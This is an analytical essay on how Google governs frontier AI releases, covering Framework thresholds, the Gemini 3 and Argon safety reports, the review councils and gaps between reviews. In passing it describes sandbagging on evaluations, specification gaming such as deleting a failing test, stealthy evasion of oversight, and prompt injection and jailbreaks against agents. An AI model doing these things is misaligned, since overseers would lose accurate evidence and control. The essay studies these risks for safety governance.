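A model can therefore pass because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because it has them but Google trusts the safeguards. Readers of a safety report need to know which reason applies. A model below every threshold should not become capable of a catastrophe if its filters are removed, but a pass that depended on filters may not hold for a customer who can have them changed, as the Pentagon reportedly can.

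Reaching a CCL also does not stop development. Google can keep training the model before its deployment safeguards are finished, as long as it considers the weights secure enough. This is reasonable for a cyber model that only a few engineers can use, but less reassuring for a model that might act against its developers, which is presumably why Google also covers high-risk internal uses in that area.

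The security condition leaves room for judgment. A model can meet the recommended level, or Google can decide that its existing protection is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Because a pass is a judgment based on tests, two careful companies could disagree about the same results. Google also says that mitigations should be proportionate, to balance safety with innovation.

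### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 under the Framework

The thresholds changed between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used version 3.0 of the framework, which covered CBRN, cyber, manipulation and ML R&D, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) had added the manipulation threshold only two months earlier, in September. There were no TCLs yet, so a finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below a CCL would leave open whether it could contribute to significant harm.

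Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Google kept its safeguards active. The result was a warning about later models as much as about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the Framework, it called for a closer look and a response plan but not a safety case.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a wider range of questions. Google assessed Argon against the CCLs for all three kinds of misuse and had independent outside testers examine it in each area. It also assessed Argon against the separate TCL for CBRN attacks, so its assessors had to distinguish significant harm from severe harm.

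The manipulation assessment is about eleven pages long, compared with about five for the CBRN CCL and two for cyber. That probably reflects how new the research is more than the size of the danger. Google calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". Testers can see whether a model has broken into a network, but it is much harder to establish that a conversation changed someone's mind, that the change lasted, and that it could lead to severe harm.

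Google also looked for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize a test, and deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests. If a model recognizes a test and does badly on purpose, testers may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. This would undermine the simplest kind of pass, where Google accepts a model because it scored below the thresholds. Better elicitation might not solve the problem if the model keeps underperforming on purpose.

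Google tested its misuse safeguards in both cyber and CBRN for coverage, which presumably means how much dangerous activity the safeguards apply to, and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Safeguards are of little use if they miss half of the dangerous topics or if a simple change of wording defeats them.

Argon's safeguards also include "trusted access" through the Fairwind Program. Limiting access can lower the residual risk without changing the model's abilities. This fits with Google's decision in September not to release Argon to the general public, though a restricted release does not by itself show that a model has reached a CCL.

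For loss of control, Google assessed Argon against the ML R&D CCLs and the stealth TCL, then went beyond those thresholds to assess the danger more broadly and listed the main assumptions behind that broader assessment. It also tested Argon for cheating, overreach, and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. A programming model does this if it gets a failing test to pass by deleting the test.

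Evidence about such behavior matters because Google can accept the risk at the stealth TCL if a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. But good behavior is weaker evidence of safety than an inability to evade oversight, which rules out that danger whatever the model tends to do. A model that has the ability and has behaved well so far might still behave differently in a situation nobody tested, so Google has good reason to keep monitoring a model even after encouraging results.

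Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in its safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. For a reader checking a release, the safety report, if there is one, is the better starting point, because a model card may include a result without showing how hard the testers tried to prove it wrong.

### Is AI speeding up Google's own research?

Google judges the research acceleration threshold differently from the others. In most areas, it has to assume that attackers may work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence, along with tests of a model's research skills.

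Google's own AI research is a good source of evidence because the company would be among the first to notice if a model made the whole process much faster. A benchmark can show that a model completes short research tasks, but AI research also involves choosing a direction, waiting for large experiments to finish and persuading colleagues to change course.

The drawback is that a model reaches the acceleration CCL only after people have used it to speed up AI development substantially. By then, the faster research may already have produced a more capable model. Early warning tests and alert thresholds therefore matter more here than in other areas. Google also leaves "substantially" and "historical rates" undefined, which gives it a lot of freedom to decide when progress is fast enough to count.

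In its report on Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose programming takes 20% of the time in a research project, and AI makes programming ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project would take 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original time, so research would be only about 22% faster. Programming's real share may be larger, and researchers who can program with less effort may run more experiments, but the slowest parts of the work still limit the overall gain.

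The fact that people are still involved is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who approves a plan in one sentence counts as involved, and so does someone who rewrites half the code. People could have a part in every change while spending far less time on each one. The hours people spend on a typical research project would be better evidence.

Comparing the test scores of successive models would also help, since the scores measure results. One unusually good model would not show that AI had sped up the research, because extra computing power could also explain the improvement. Google would have to estimate how well the model would have scored with the same computing power and less help from AI.

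AI could contribute substantially to progress even if the pace stays steady. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's models gain 10 points a year on a set of tests, at first entirely through human work. As the easier improvements run out, human work might add only 6 points a year and AI the other 4. AI would then be a major factor in the developer's progress, but scores would still rise at the old rate, and the model would not have reached the acceleration CCL.

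Google also has reasons to delay concluding that a model has reached this CCL. It would then need a safety case before releasing the model externally or putting it to high-risk internal uses, and it recommends level 3 security for such a model.

The October report's finding also covers only the period up to Argon. Google announced Carbon later that month, and faster releases are one of the signs it should look for, although it may have developed the two models in parallel. Google needs to repeat the assessment as newer models take over more of the research.

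## Combining the reviews at a model release

When Google puts a new Gemini model into its consumer products, it has to satisfy both the Frontier Safety Framework and the AI Principles. Google has not published a full timeline for any release, but it has described most of the stages in general terms. The best-documented recent example is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

### The path of Gemini 3 Pro

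The sequence below combines three of Google's accounts: Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023); Google's (2025) report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization; and Google's February 2026 progress report. "Inferred" marks a step that Google has described as its usual practice but has not confirmed for Gemini 3 Pro.

1. Early assessment (inferred). A Google DeepMind team called Responsible Development and Innovation considers whether a proposed model could pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team works with the developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which describes the likely risks, the benefits and the planned safeguards. They update it as the model develops.
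2. Training and development evaluations (inferred). The developers filter the training data, train the model and test it repeatedly so that they can correct problems along the way.
3. Assurance evaluations (inferred). Evaluators outside the development team test the model, and DeepMind's reviewers use the results.
4. Frontier evaluations (confirmed). Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against the CCLs. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.
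5. Model launch review (inferred). The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release.
6. Application reviews (inferred). Teams that want to use the model in products such as the Gemini app or Chrome submit their own launches for review.

Google has also confirmed that Gemini 3 went through safety reviews based on the AI Principles, but not who carried them out.

The order of the reviews is also partly inferred. The frontier evaluations must have come before the public launch, because the Framework requires them before a new model's first general release. A product team can start its own review while the model is still in testing, but it presumably cannot launch before the forum approves the model. The assurance and frontier evaluations may well have overlapped.

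The most important inferred link is that the people who approve a launch see the frontier test results. Google has not said that the forum receives these results, but it very likely does, because the Framework makes a release conditional on them. It is less certain that the reviewers of each product see them.

Application reviews cover risks from the product's design. When Google gave Gemini control of web pages in Chrome, it added a separate model that can veto actions the user did not intend. It also restricted the agent to data related to its task and had it check every page for prompt injection, hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Google had already tested Gemini 3's resistance to prompt injection, but a browser agent is especially exposed because it reads pages written by strangers while it has access to the user's accounts.

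A model can also go through the later steps more than once. Google usually tests a system internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small share of its users. It requires additional tests before opening a product to people under 18, and it delays release in some countries and languages.

Google also took a gradual approach with Gemini 4. On September 30, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model that was "rolling out soon", and Google restricted access to it at first.

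### Evaluators outside the development team

Developers use development evaluations to improve a model, so they see similar questions repeatedly. This makes the tests good for finding faults but weak evidence that the faults are gone. In an invented example, a team trains a model on a set of dangerous requests until it refuses 99% of them. Outside evaluators then try new requests, and the model refuses only 90%. The developers' test suggested that 1% of dangerous requests would succeed, but 10% of the new ones did.

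People outside the team also have less reason to hope for a good result, but they still work for Google, so an assurance evaluation is not an external audit.

Google gets some evidence from outsiders. It says that outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, an earlier model. Some testers worked full-time, and others worked one or two days a week. Google reports outside results to its governance groups as well as to the internal team, which makes it harder for developers to ignore bad news.

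Google seems to have used assurance evaluations under both sets of rules in early 2025. In version 2.0 of the Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) planned to use them to test the safeguards behind a safety case. In later versions, Google refers more generally to automated evaluations and red teaming.

In its OECD report, Google also lists child safety harms alongside offensive cyber abilities, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and persuasion as risks it tested for in frontier models. No Framework threshold covers child safety. Google tests the model itself for ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones, so the two sets of rules do not divide neatly into one for models and one for products.

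Outsiders learn little from knowing only that assurance evaluations took place. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been through development and assurance evaluations before its release. Google had not yet published the model card, so readers could not tell whether the model had done well.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) considers the early ethics assessments and, later, the assurance results. Its members are a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders, and by October 2023 it had been meeting regularly for more than five years. It can recommend conditions as well as a yes or no. Google DeepMind says the council can also prompt new safeguards, such as the SynthID watermark.

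Google has never clearly given the RSC a veto. In 2023 the RSC made "recommendations" about whether to continue developing or deploying a model. In April 2025 Google said the RSC's decisions would "inform releases". In February 2026 Google wrote that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" and did not mention the RSC. The most natural reading is that the RSC advises and the forum decides, but the forum may instead have replaced the RSC.

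The AGI Safety Council, also at DeepMind, had a narrower role. Under version 2.0 of the Framework, it was one of the bodies that could approve a response plan, and it periodically reviewed how Google was implementing the Framework. It appears to be separate from the AGI Futures Council, which includes members of Alphabet's board and gives long-term advice.

The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole. Google has published very little about it, but its name suggests it considers legal and regulatory duties. Of the three councils named in version 2.0, it was the only one outside the lab that builds the models, so it could have brought in people with less at stake in a particular release.

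Google DeepMind's 2023 letter also mentions a Responsible AI Council, on which senior Google executives assessed "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. That role is close to the ATRC's old one, so the council may be the ATRC's successor or the ATRC under a new name. Google has not confirmed either.

### Who accepts the remaining frontier risk

Under the Framework, someone has to approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Someone also has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable before a model with dangerous abilities goes to users. The table shows how Google assigned these two decisions in the last three versions of the Framework.

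| Version | Who approves a response plan | Who accepts the risk before release | Where acceptance is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust and Compliance Council | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | General availability |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | External releases and, for AI research risks, large-scale internal use |
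| 3.1 (April 2026) | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | External releases and, for AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal use |

Google removed the councils' names in version 3.0, not version 3.1. In version 2.0, Google had named them only for response plans. The more important decision, whether to accept a safety case and release the model, already belonged to a body Google did not name.

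Version 3.0 was also stricter in requiring approval for external releases short of general availability and for some internal uses. But Google dropped a sentence from version 2.0 saying that a response plan could put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were inadequate. The current Framework still bars Google from releasing a model externally until the company accepts the risk, but it does not mention pausing development in response to an alert.

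The "governance function" could be the Launch Review forum. The forum approves model releases, and accepting the frontier risk is a condition for release, so it would be simplest for one body to do both. Alternatively, the RSC or the AGI Safety Council could accept the risk first, and the forum could then consider everything else. The forum is a less obvious choice for high-risk internal uses, such as letting a model automate AI research, because those may not involve a launch.

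Version 3.1 has a new one-paragraph section on governance. Google writes there that it has clearly assigned responsibilities across the organization, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI team member, objects that Google does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also notes that the document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The approver may therefore sit outside the lab, but the name change is weak evidence for that.

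Google often reorganizes its responsibility teams, so a document that named a committee could soon be out of date. A general term avoids this problem, but Google could also avoid it by describing the approver without naming it. For instance, it could commit to including someone from outside DeepMind who can block a release. That would answer outsiders' main question, which is whether the people who want to launch the model can also approve its risks.

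### Which review handles which harm

Google does not publish a list that divides harms between the two sets of rules. The table below is a reconstruction from its policies, its product safeguards and the Framework.

| Harm | AI Principles reviews and product safety work | Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Main responsibility: testing for unfair or demeaning treatment of groups | Not covered |
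| Privacy | Main responsibility: preventing leaks of personal data and giving users control over their data | Not covered |
| Harmful content | Main responsibility: policies on child safety, sexual content, dangerous content and medical information | Covered only if it could contribute to a risk listed below |
| Product security | Main responsibility: protection against prompt injection and other attacks | Covers theft and tampering with model weights |
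| Weapons uplift | Rules and filters against dangerous instructions | Main responsibility: CBRN thresholds for significant and severe harm |
| Cyberattack | Rules against misuse, with monitoring of accounts | Main responsibility for severe harm: one threshold |
| Manipulation | Tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and research on users' wellbeing | Main responsibility for severe harm: one exploratory threshold |
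| Misalignment | Limits on what an agent can do, with user confirmation for sensitive actions | Main responsibility: thresholds for stealth and for AI research abilities |

A model has to pass both the launch review and the frontier safety evaluations. The Frontier Safety Framework notes that other concerns may lead Google to apply stricter safeguards than the Framework itself calls for. So a model can be below every frontier threshold and still fail because it leaks personal data. Nor does treating everyone fairly make up for being able to help build a biological weapon.

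### Harms that fall under both sets of rules

The two reviews can reach different conclusions about the same model when it answers dangerous chemistry questions. If a user asks which household products give off poisonous gas when mixed, a content reviewer would accept a warning not to combine them but reject instructions for making as much gas as possible. A frontier evaluator would have little interest in either answer, because someone planning an attack could find the same facts on a product label.

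Conversely, a model might refuse every request that mentions a weapon but still help a patient user solve a problem in producing one through dozens of harmless-looking questions. Each answer could pass a content test even though the conversation as a whole gives the user meaningful help. Frontier evaluators therefore need to test whether a model can assist with a long project, which takes much more work than grading single replies.

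Both groups of reviewers may rely on the same filter but judge it differently. Product reviewers also have to check that the filter isn't too strict, since it could stop a student from getting help with chemistry homework. If they loosen it, they may weaken the safeguard that made the frontier risk acceptable. Whoever changes the filter has to tell both groups.

Manipulation can also harm one person or a whole society. An AI companion that persuades a lonely user to cancel plans with friends is a serious problem for a product reviewer, but it is far below a CCL. The Framework covers influence on a much larger scale, such as a political group using a model to hold a million individually tailored conversations before an election. Most of the messages could be polite and even accurate, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

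Google was testing frontier models for persuasion by April 2025, about five months before it added the manipulation threshold. During those months, a worrying result could have influenced the RSC or a launch decision, but no threshold in the Framework required Google to act on it. When Google added the threshold, it recommended relatively light security for models that reach it, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can build defenses.

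Misalignment also includes everyday failures to follow the user's intentions, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong item. The veto and confirmation steps in Chrome may catch that mistake. A model that hides its actions from Google's staff would be a far more serious problem, and a confirmation step would not help much if the model could mislead the person confirming.

### Why the methods differ

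AI Principles reviewers have rated harms by their size, likelihood and frequency, while frontier evaluators start by checking what a model can do. Putting every harm on one scale and dealing with the largest first would be unreliable, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a model gives biased answers that cost a million people 20 dollars each a year, perhaps by steering them toward worse financial products. The expected harm is:

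1,000,000 × $20 = $20 million a year

The same model might also help someone cause a catastrophe that does 100 billion dollars of damage. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is:

$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million a year

At odds of 1 in 1,000, it is:

$100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million a year

Bias is twice as harmful as the catastrophe at the lower odds and a fifth as harmful at the higher odds. The two are equally harmful at odds of 1 in 5,000, and a reasonable expert could put the odds above or below that.

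Google can check the bias estimate after launch by sampling the model's answers, following up complaints and comparing results for different groups. If the cost turns out to be 25 dollars a person, Google can correct the estimate.

Google cannot check the odds of a catastrophe in the same way. The chance of using the model for ten years without a catastrophe is about 99.9% if the yearly odds are 1 in 10,000, and about 99% if they are 1 in 1,000. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help Google decide between the two estimates, even though one is ten times the other. Blocked requests can show how often people attempt something dangerous, but they are poor evidence of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

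In its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from CBRN attacks "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are so scarce. It still uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve the most attention. This seems right, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still be good enough to tell a minor danger from an enormous one.

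A capability threshold lets testers start by finding out whether a model helps people through a difficult step in making a weapon, which they can do without knowing how many people will ever try. Experts who disagree about the odds of an attack can still agree on what happened in the test.

Google still has to consider probability when it sets its misuse thresholds, because it defines most of them by the expected harm a model would add. It has to do so again when it decides whether safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The threshold makes the judgment more manageable by separating what the model can do from what people are likely to do with it.

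The main disadvantage of a threshold is that it doesn't account for harm below it. Cyberattacks have a CCL but no lower TCL. Suppose a model falls just short of the CCL but helps criminals carry out 10,000 extra small attacks a year, each costing the victim 3,000 dollars. That is 30 million dollars of harm, more than the bias in the earlier example, yet the model's risk would still be acceptable under the Framework. Google might look more closely if the model reached an alert threshold, but it would have to deal with the smaller attacks through its misuse rules and account monitoring.

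Keeping the methods separate also makes it harder to dismiss either kind of risk. If Google ranked everything on one scale, a team could argue that bias hardly matters next to a possible catastrophe, or that a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about. With separate requirements, a model has to meet both, whatever the chance of a catastrophe. But Google still has to divide its testers, time and computing power between the two kinds of work, which it cannot do sensibly without some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

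## Finding risks that no review is responsible for

Each of Google's two sets of rules covers harms that the other leaves out. A risk can still go unnoticed if neither set covers it or if nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

### A test with five questions

To look for a gap, take one risk and ask:

1. Do Google's rules name the risk?
2. What event starts a review of it?
3. Who carries out the review?
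4. What evidence do they see?
5. Who can stop the release?

If any of the five questions has no answer, there is a gap. Suppose Google is about to release a new flagship model, and the worry is that it could help someone make a chemical weapon. The Framework names that risk. The first external release triggers an assessment, Google's staff run it with tests designed around the threat, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk if the model has reached a threshold. All five have answers, so there is no gap, although the tests could still be wrong.

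The last answer is weak because Google does not name the governance function. But if an unnamed approver counted as a missing one, every case would fail and the test would be useless. It is more informative to assume that someone has the power to refuse approval and focus on the other four questions.

The test covers only published rules, and Google may have internal rules that fill a gap. In the table, "closed" means the published rules answer all five questions. "Narrowed" means a rule or practice covers much of the risk but leaves part of it to somebody's discretion. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to tell whether anyone is responsible.

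| Case | Weakest point | Best reply | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product gives a cleared model new tools | A new tool does not clearly start a frontier assessment | Google tests models with tools it expects, and tests agents separately | Narrowed |
| Many small updates add up | General benchmarks can miss a dangerous skill | Google compares each update with the last fully assessed version | Narrowed, nearly closed |
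| Google uses a model internally | Someone first has to label the use "high-risk" | Staff controls and periodic misalignment assessments | Narrowed for misuse, unknown for misalignment |
| A small outside trial skips the capability assessment | "Small" has no stated limit | The approver must allow for the model being dangerous | Narrowed |
| A deal changes filters or access | No rule names a contract change as a reason for review | The change may count as a new external release | Narrowed for one program, otherwise unknown |
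| A specialized model is not "frontier" | The usual tests may not suit it | Google can assess it anyway, and did so for AlphaFold 3 | Narrowed for AlphaFold 3, unknown for newer models |
| A product does a little harm to very many people | No published threshold | Monitoring after launch | Unknown |

### New tools for a cleared model

Suppose Google clears a model that can plan a cyberattack but has no way to carry one out. Six months later, a product team connects the same model to a browser and a program that runs code, and lets it work for hours without supervision. People can now do much more with the model than when Google cleared it.

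Google checks for material capability changes after a round of post-training, and when it releases a new version, it decides whether to repeat the full assessment. Connecting a tool to a model involves no training and creates no new version, so it does not clearly trigger either process. Yet Google recognizes in the Framework that the surrounding system can matter more than the model, and it expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

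The best reply is that Google tries to test future products in advance. During the first assessment, staff add scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks, to measure "the capabilities of systems that will likely be produced with the model". If the testers' scaffolding is better than anything a product team builds over the next year, the later products add little new capability. This should work well for expected tools such as browsers and code, but it works less well for a combination that nobody has thought of, such as a link to a specialized model that does not exist yet.

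Google also tests agents separately from the models they run on. Google's February 2026 report describes a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates long online interactions and current attacks. Testing an agent on the live internet could hurt real people and cause legal problems. In the sandbox, a fake web page can trick the agent into handing over a password without anyone losing an account. Google was also introducing "Buddy Agents", programs that log what the tested agent does and check in real time whether it follows the rules. For Chrome, security researchers wrote a set of attacks, and language models then produced many more versions of them.

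This testing was incomplete when Google described it, and the company was still developing ways to test how agents behave over many steps with a user's personal data. Most of the published detail concerns agents that go wrong, for instance because a web page hijacks them. A frontier evaluator also has to ask what harm could result when an agent does exactly what a criminal tells it to do.

In December 2025, Google researchers described an even harder version of the problem, a possible future in which many specialized agents together perform complex tasks that none of them could do alone. They recommended overseeing the whole network as well as aligning each model. Testing the models one at a time could miss such a network completely.

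The gap is narrowed because a new product still needs a launch review and the original frontier tests may have covered its tools. But the published rules don't link the launch review to those tests. Application reviewers could link them by checking whether the tests included the product's tools and sending the model back to the evaluators if they did not.

### Small updates that add up

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a review if Google compares each update only with the one before. Suppose a model needs a new assessment when its test score rises by 10 points, and Google releases five updates that each add 3 points. Compared with the previous version, no update reaches the limit, even though the fifth scores 15 points higher than the original. If testers instead compare each update with the original, the fourth scores 12 points higher and needs an assessment.

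Google uses the safer method of measuring improvement "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", so small gains add up until someone has to consider them. Google noticed one such update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the cyber alert threshold three months after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

However, the comparison is only as good as the benchmarks. A model that scores 97% on a test can gain at most 3 more points, no matter how much it improves. Short tests also provide little evidence of whether a model can work on one problem for days. This matters for recent models, since Kavukcuoglu presented long-horizon work as one of Gemini 4 Carbon's main strengths.

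An update can also weaken a safeguard without adding any new ability. If users complained that a model refused harmless requests, Google might relax its refusals slightly in three successive updates. Its refusal rate for dangerous requests might fall from 99% to 98%, 97% and then 96%. Each step would look minor, but the model would end up answering four times as many dangerous requests as before. The rule for repeating a capability assessment would not require a new one, because the model would be no more capable.

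Google also says its process should allow it "to detect substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". It repeats earlier tests on live products and checks whether a known problem in one application has appeared in others. These tests would reveal the falling refusal rate if testers compared the results with those from the original approval. Google does not say whether they do, but it would be odd to use a fixed baseline for capabilities but not for safeguards.

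### Models that stay inside Google

Google's employees can use a model that outsiders have never seen. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, Google requires safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development".

Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. That is a fair argument for a small group of engineers whose managers know what each of them is doing. It weakens as more employees get access, particularly to a version without filters, because an outsider needs to steal only one account. Google is stricter about insiders who might steal model weights, which makes some sense because it can cut off an employee's access but can't stop a thief from copying stolen weights.

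Misalignment is harder to deal with because the model itself could cause the harm, so a background check on its users would not help. Google has to accept the misalignment risk before a "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure.

Someone has to decide which uses belong in that category, and this could be difficult for uses of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves algorithms. Google has used it to run its data centers more efficiently, improve the design of its AI chips and speed up the training of Gemini models, including the ones that power AlphaEvolve. Engineers could disagree about whether this is ordinary code optimization or a clear case of AI helping to build its successor. If the decision falls to an engineer who considers it ordinary optimization, the use may never reach the people who accept high-risk uses.

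A model could also help with AI research inside Google for months before anyone has tested whether it needs special controls. Google commits to a critical capability assessment before a new model's first external release. The rules for high-risk internal use apply once a model has reached a threshold, but Google may not know that it has until it does the assessment.

In practice, Google probably tests earlier than that. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, referred to evaluations during development. If a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google promises periodic assessments that take high-risk internal uses into account. It also promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Google's October 2026 report on Argon also has a section on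 AI control, which usually means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned.

Google's controls on employees narrow the gap for misuse. For misalignment, the important decision is whether to classify a use as high-risk, and Google has not said who makes that decision.

### Small trials outside Google

Under a footnote to the Framework, Google can make "low-risk external deployments" without first doing a critical capability assessment. These are small, private releases to particular groups or organizations. The governance function must still find the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL", meaning either kind of threshold.

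That condition makes the exemption much stricter than it sounds. The trial has to be safe enough even if the model turns out to be dangerous, so an approver cannot rely on the argument that the model is probably harmless. A trial with 20 security researchers working on Google's own computers might meet that standard, but sending the model's weights to 20 companies should not.

The weaker point is that "small" has no number attached, and several small trials can make a large one. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance of losing at least one is:

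1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

With 5,000 accounts, it is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If Google ran 100 trials with 50 accounts each, every approver could reasonably call their own trial low-risk, but Google would still almost certainly lose an account. Someone therefore has to keep a running total across trials, but Google has not said whether anyone does.

In July 2026 Google expanded this kind of access to its models and agents for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. Axios reports that such access counts as a low-risk restricted release under the Framework. The partners are easier to trace than anonymous members of the public, and some want to design vaccines. But experts with a laboratory can do more with a model's help than most people can, so a stolen account or a dishonest partner could be unusually dangerous.

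The exemption matters only if Google uses it to skip an assessment. King told Axios that no model had reached a CCL by then, and that Google would not launch such a model without appropriate safeguards. For Argon, which came later, Google published a full set of capability assessments within weeks of announcing restricted access. The public record therefore contains no clear case of a trial replacing an assessment, and the condition in the footnote also limits the exemption.

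### Contracts that change the safeguards

The Pentagon's contract reportedly requires Google to help adjust filters on request. No published rule lists such a request as a reason to repeat a frontier review.

There is a good argument that the Framework covers it anyway. Google defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", and a version with weaker filters for one customer fits that definition. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, the governance function would have to accept the risk again. Google also tells its assessors to consider the chance that safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and a contractual right to have filters changed is an obvious way to deactivate them.

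A deal team could just as easily see the change as a new setting on a model that Google has already released. Which reading Google uses could determine whether frontier evaluators hear about the request. If the model is below every threshold, the deal reviewers would still have to consider what other harms the filters had been preventing, such as harassment or leaks of personal data.

The Fairwind Program shows how a deal can loosen access more carefully. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced it as a way for selected Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies to find and fix weaknesses in their software. These partners need help with work that would look suspicious from an ordinary user.

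Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows partners to simulate attacks with authorization, reverse-engineer software, and analyze malware, but only for defense or academic research. Partners can give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams. Each user must have an individual login protected against phishing, and the partner must track what its employees do.

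One weakness of these terms is that partners do some of the tracking themselves, so if one of their testers attacks a company that has not agreed to it, the partner may learn of the attack before Google does. But Google's safety report on Argon lists the program under trusted access, so the people who prepared the report evidently knew about the special access. The published rules for other deals don't include this link between special access and the safety report. The gap is therefore narrower for Fairwind, but it is unknown whether anyone makes the same connection for classified contracts.

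### Specialized models and AlphaFold 3

A model can be dangerous in one field and still fall outside the Framework. Google defines frontier models as ones that "display significant generality", with reasoning abilities close to or beyond those of its other models. A system that only predicts protein shapes does not qualify, however well it does so.

Google can still choose to look at such a model, because the Framework says it "may also" check "models not on the frontier" for material capability changes, to decide whether they need a full assessment. But this check relies partly on general benchmarks, and a protein model cannot be tested on general knowledge. The check is much more useful for a small language model. Google tested its open Gemma models, for example, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

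The review of AlphaFold 3 is the best public example of a review outside the Framework. Google announced the model on May 8, 2024, nine days before it published the Framework's first version. DeepMind's senior Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment.

Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) explain the reviewers' reasoning in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. They distinguish chatbots, which could give an attacker information or help with a failed experiment, from biological design tools, which could help a skilled person make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. They argue that AlphaFold 3 is neither, because it predicts the structure of molecules and does not design new ones.

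For comparison, the team used the Protein Data Bank, a public database that already contained about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, some from viruses and other pathogens. The team concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase the risk compared with other advanced structure prediction tools.

This review was thorough, and the answers to most of the five questions are clear. Its main limitation is that it assessed one tool at a time. A structure predictor might be harmless alone but useful to someone who also has a design tool. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold's success has supported progress in protein design, and they list assessing whole suites of biological tools as possible future work.

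When Google opened AlphaFold Server, a free website for using the model, it also tested a safeguard by blocking a small number of viral protein sequences. It wanted to learn how screening might work for more powerful models.

Access to AlphaFold 3 then changed. The model first appeared without open code, which many academics criticized, according to ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. The editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to suggest that the reasons were biosecurity and ethics, but the writer of the piece found no explicit statement of this from DeepMind. By February 2025, Google was telling scientists they could also use the model through open code and weights.

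Anyone who runs their own copy avoids the block on the server. That probably made little difference to the risk, because the block was an experiment and the original conclusion did not depend on it. But the change should have started a new review, and Google's 2025 account describes only the pre-launch assessment. Google may have done a second one without mentioning it.

Less is public about Google's newer biology models. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a process of threat modeling, evaluation, safeguards and monitoring for "our models, like Gemini". It also names AlphaGenome, which predicts how genetic mutations affect gene activity, and a drug design engine from Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, but it does not describe a safety assessment of either. The drug design engine deserves particular attention because it is closer to a design tool than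 AlphaFold 3 was, and it is unclear whether Google's reviewers have any authority over it.

Google cannot count on others to catch what it misses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for sequences that resemble known dangers, but a design tool might produce a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble them. According to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*, predicting whether a new sequence is likely to be harmful from its function remains an open technical challenge.

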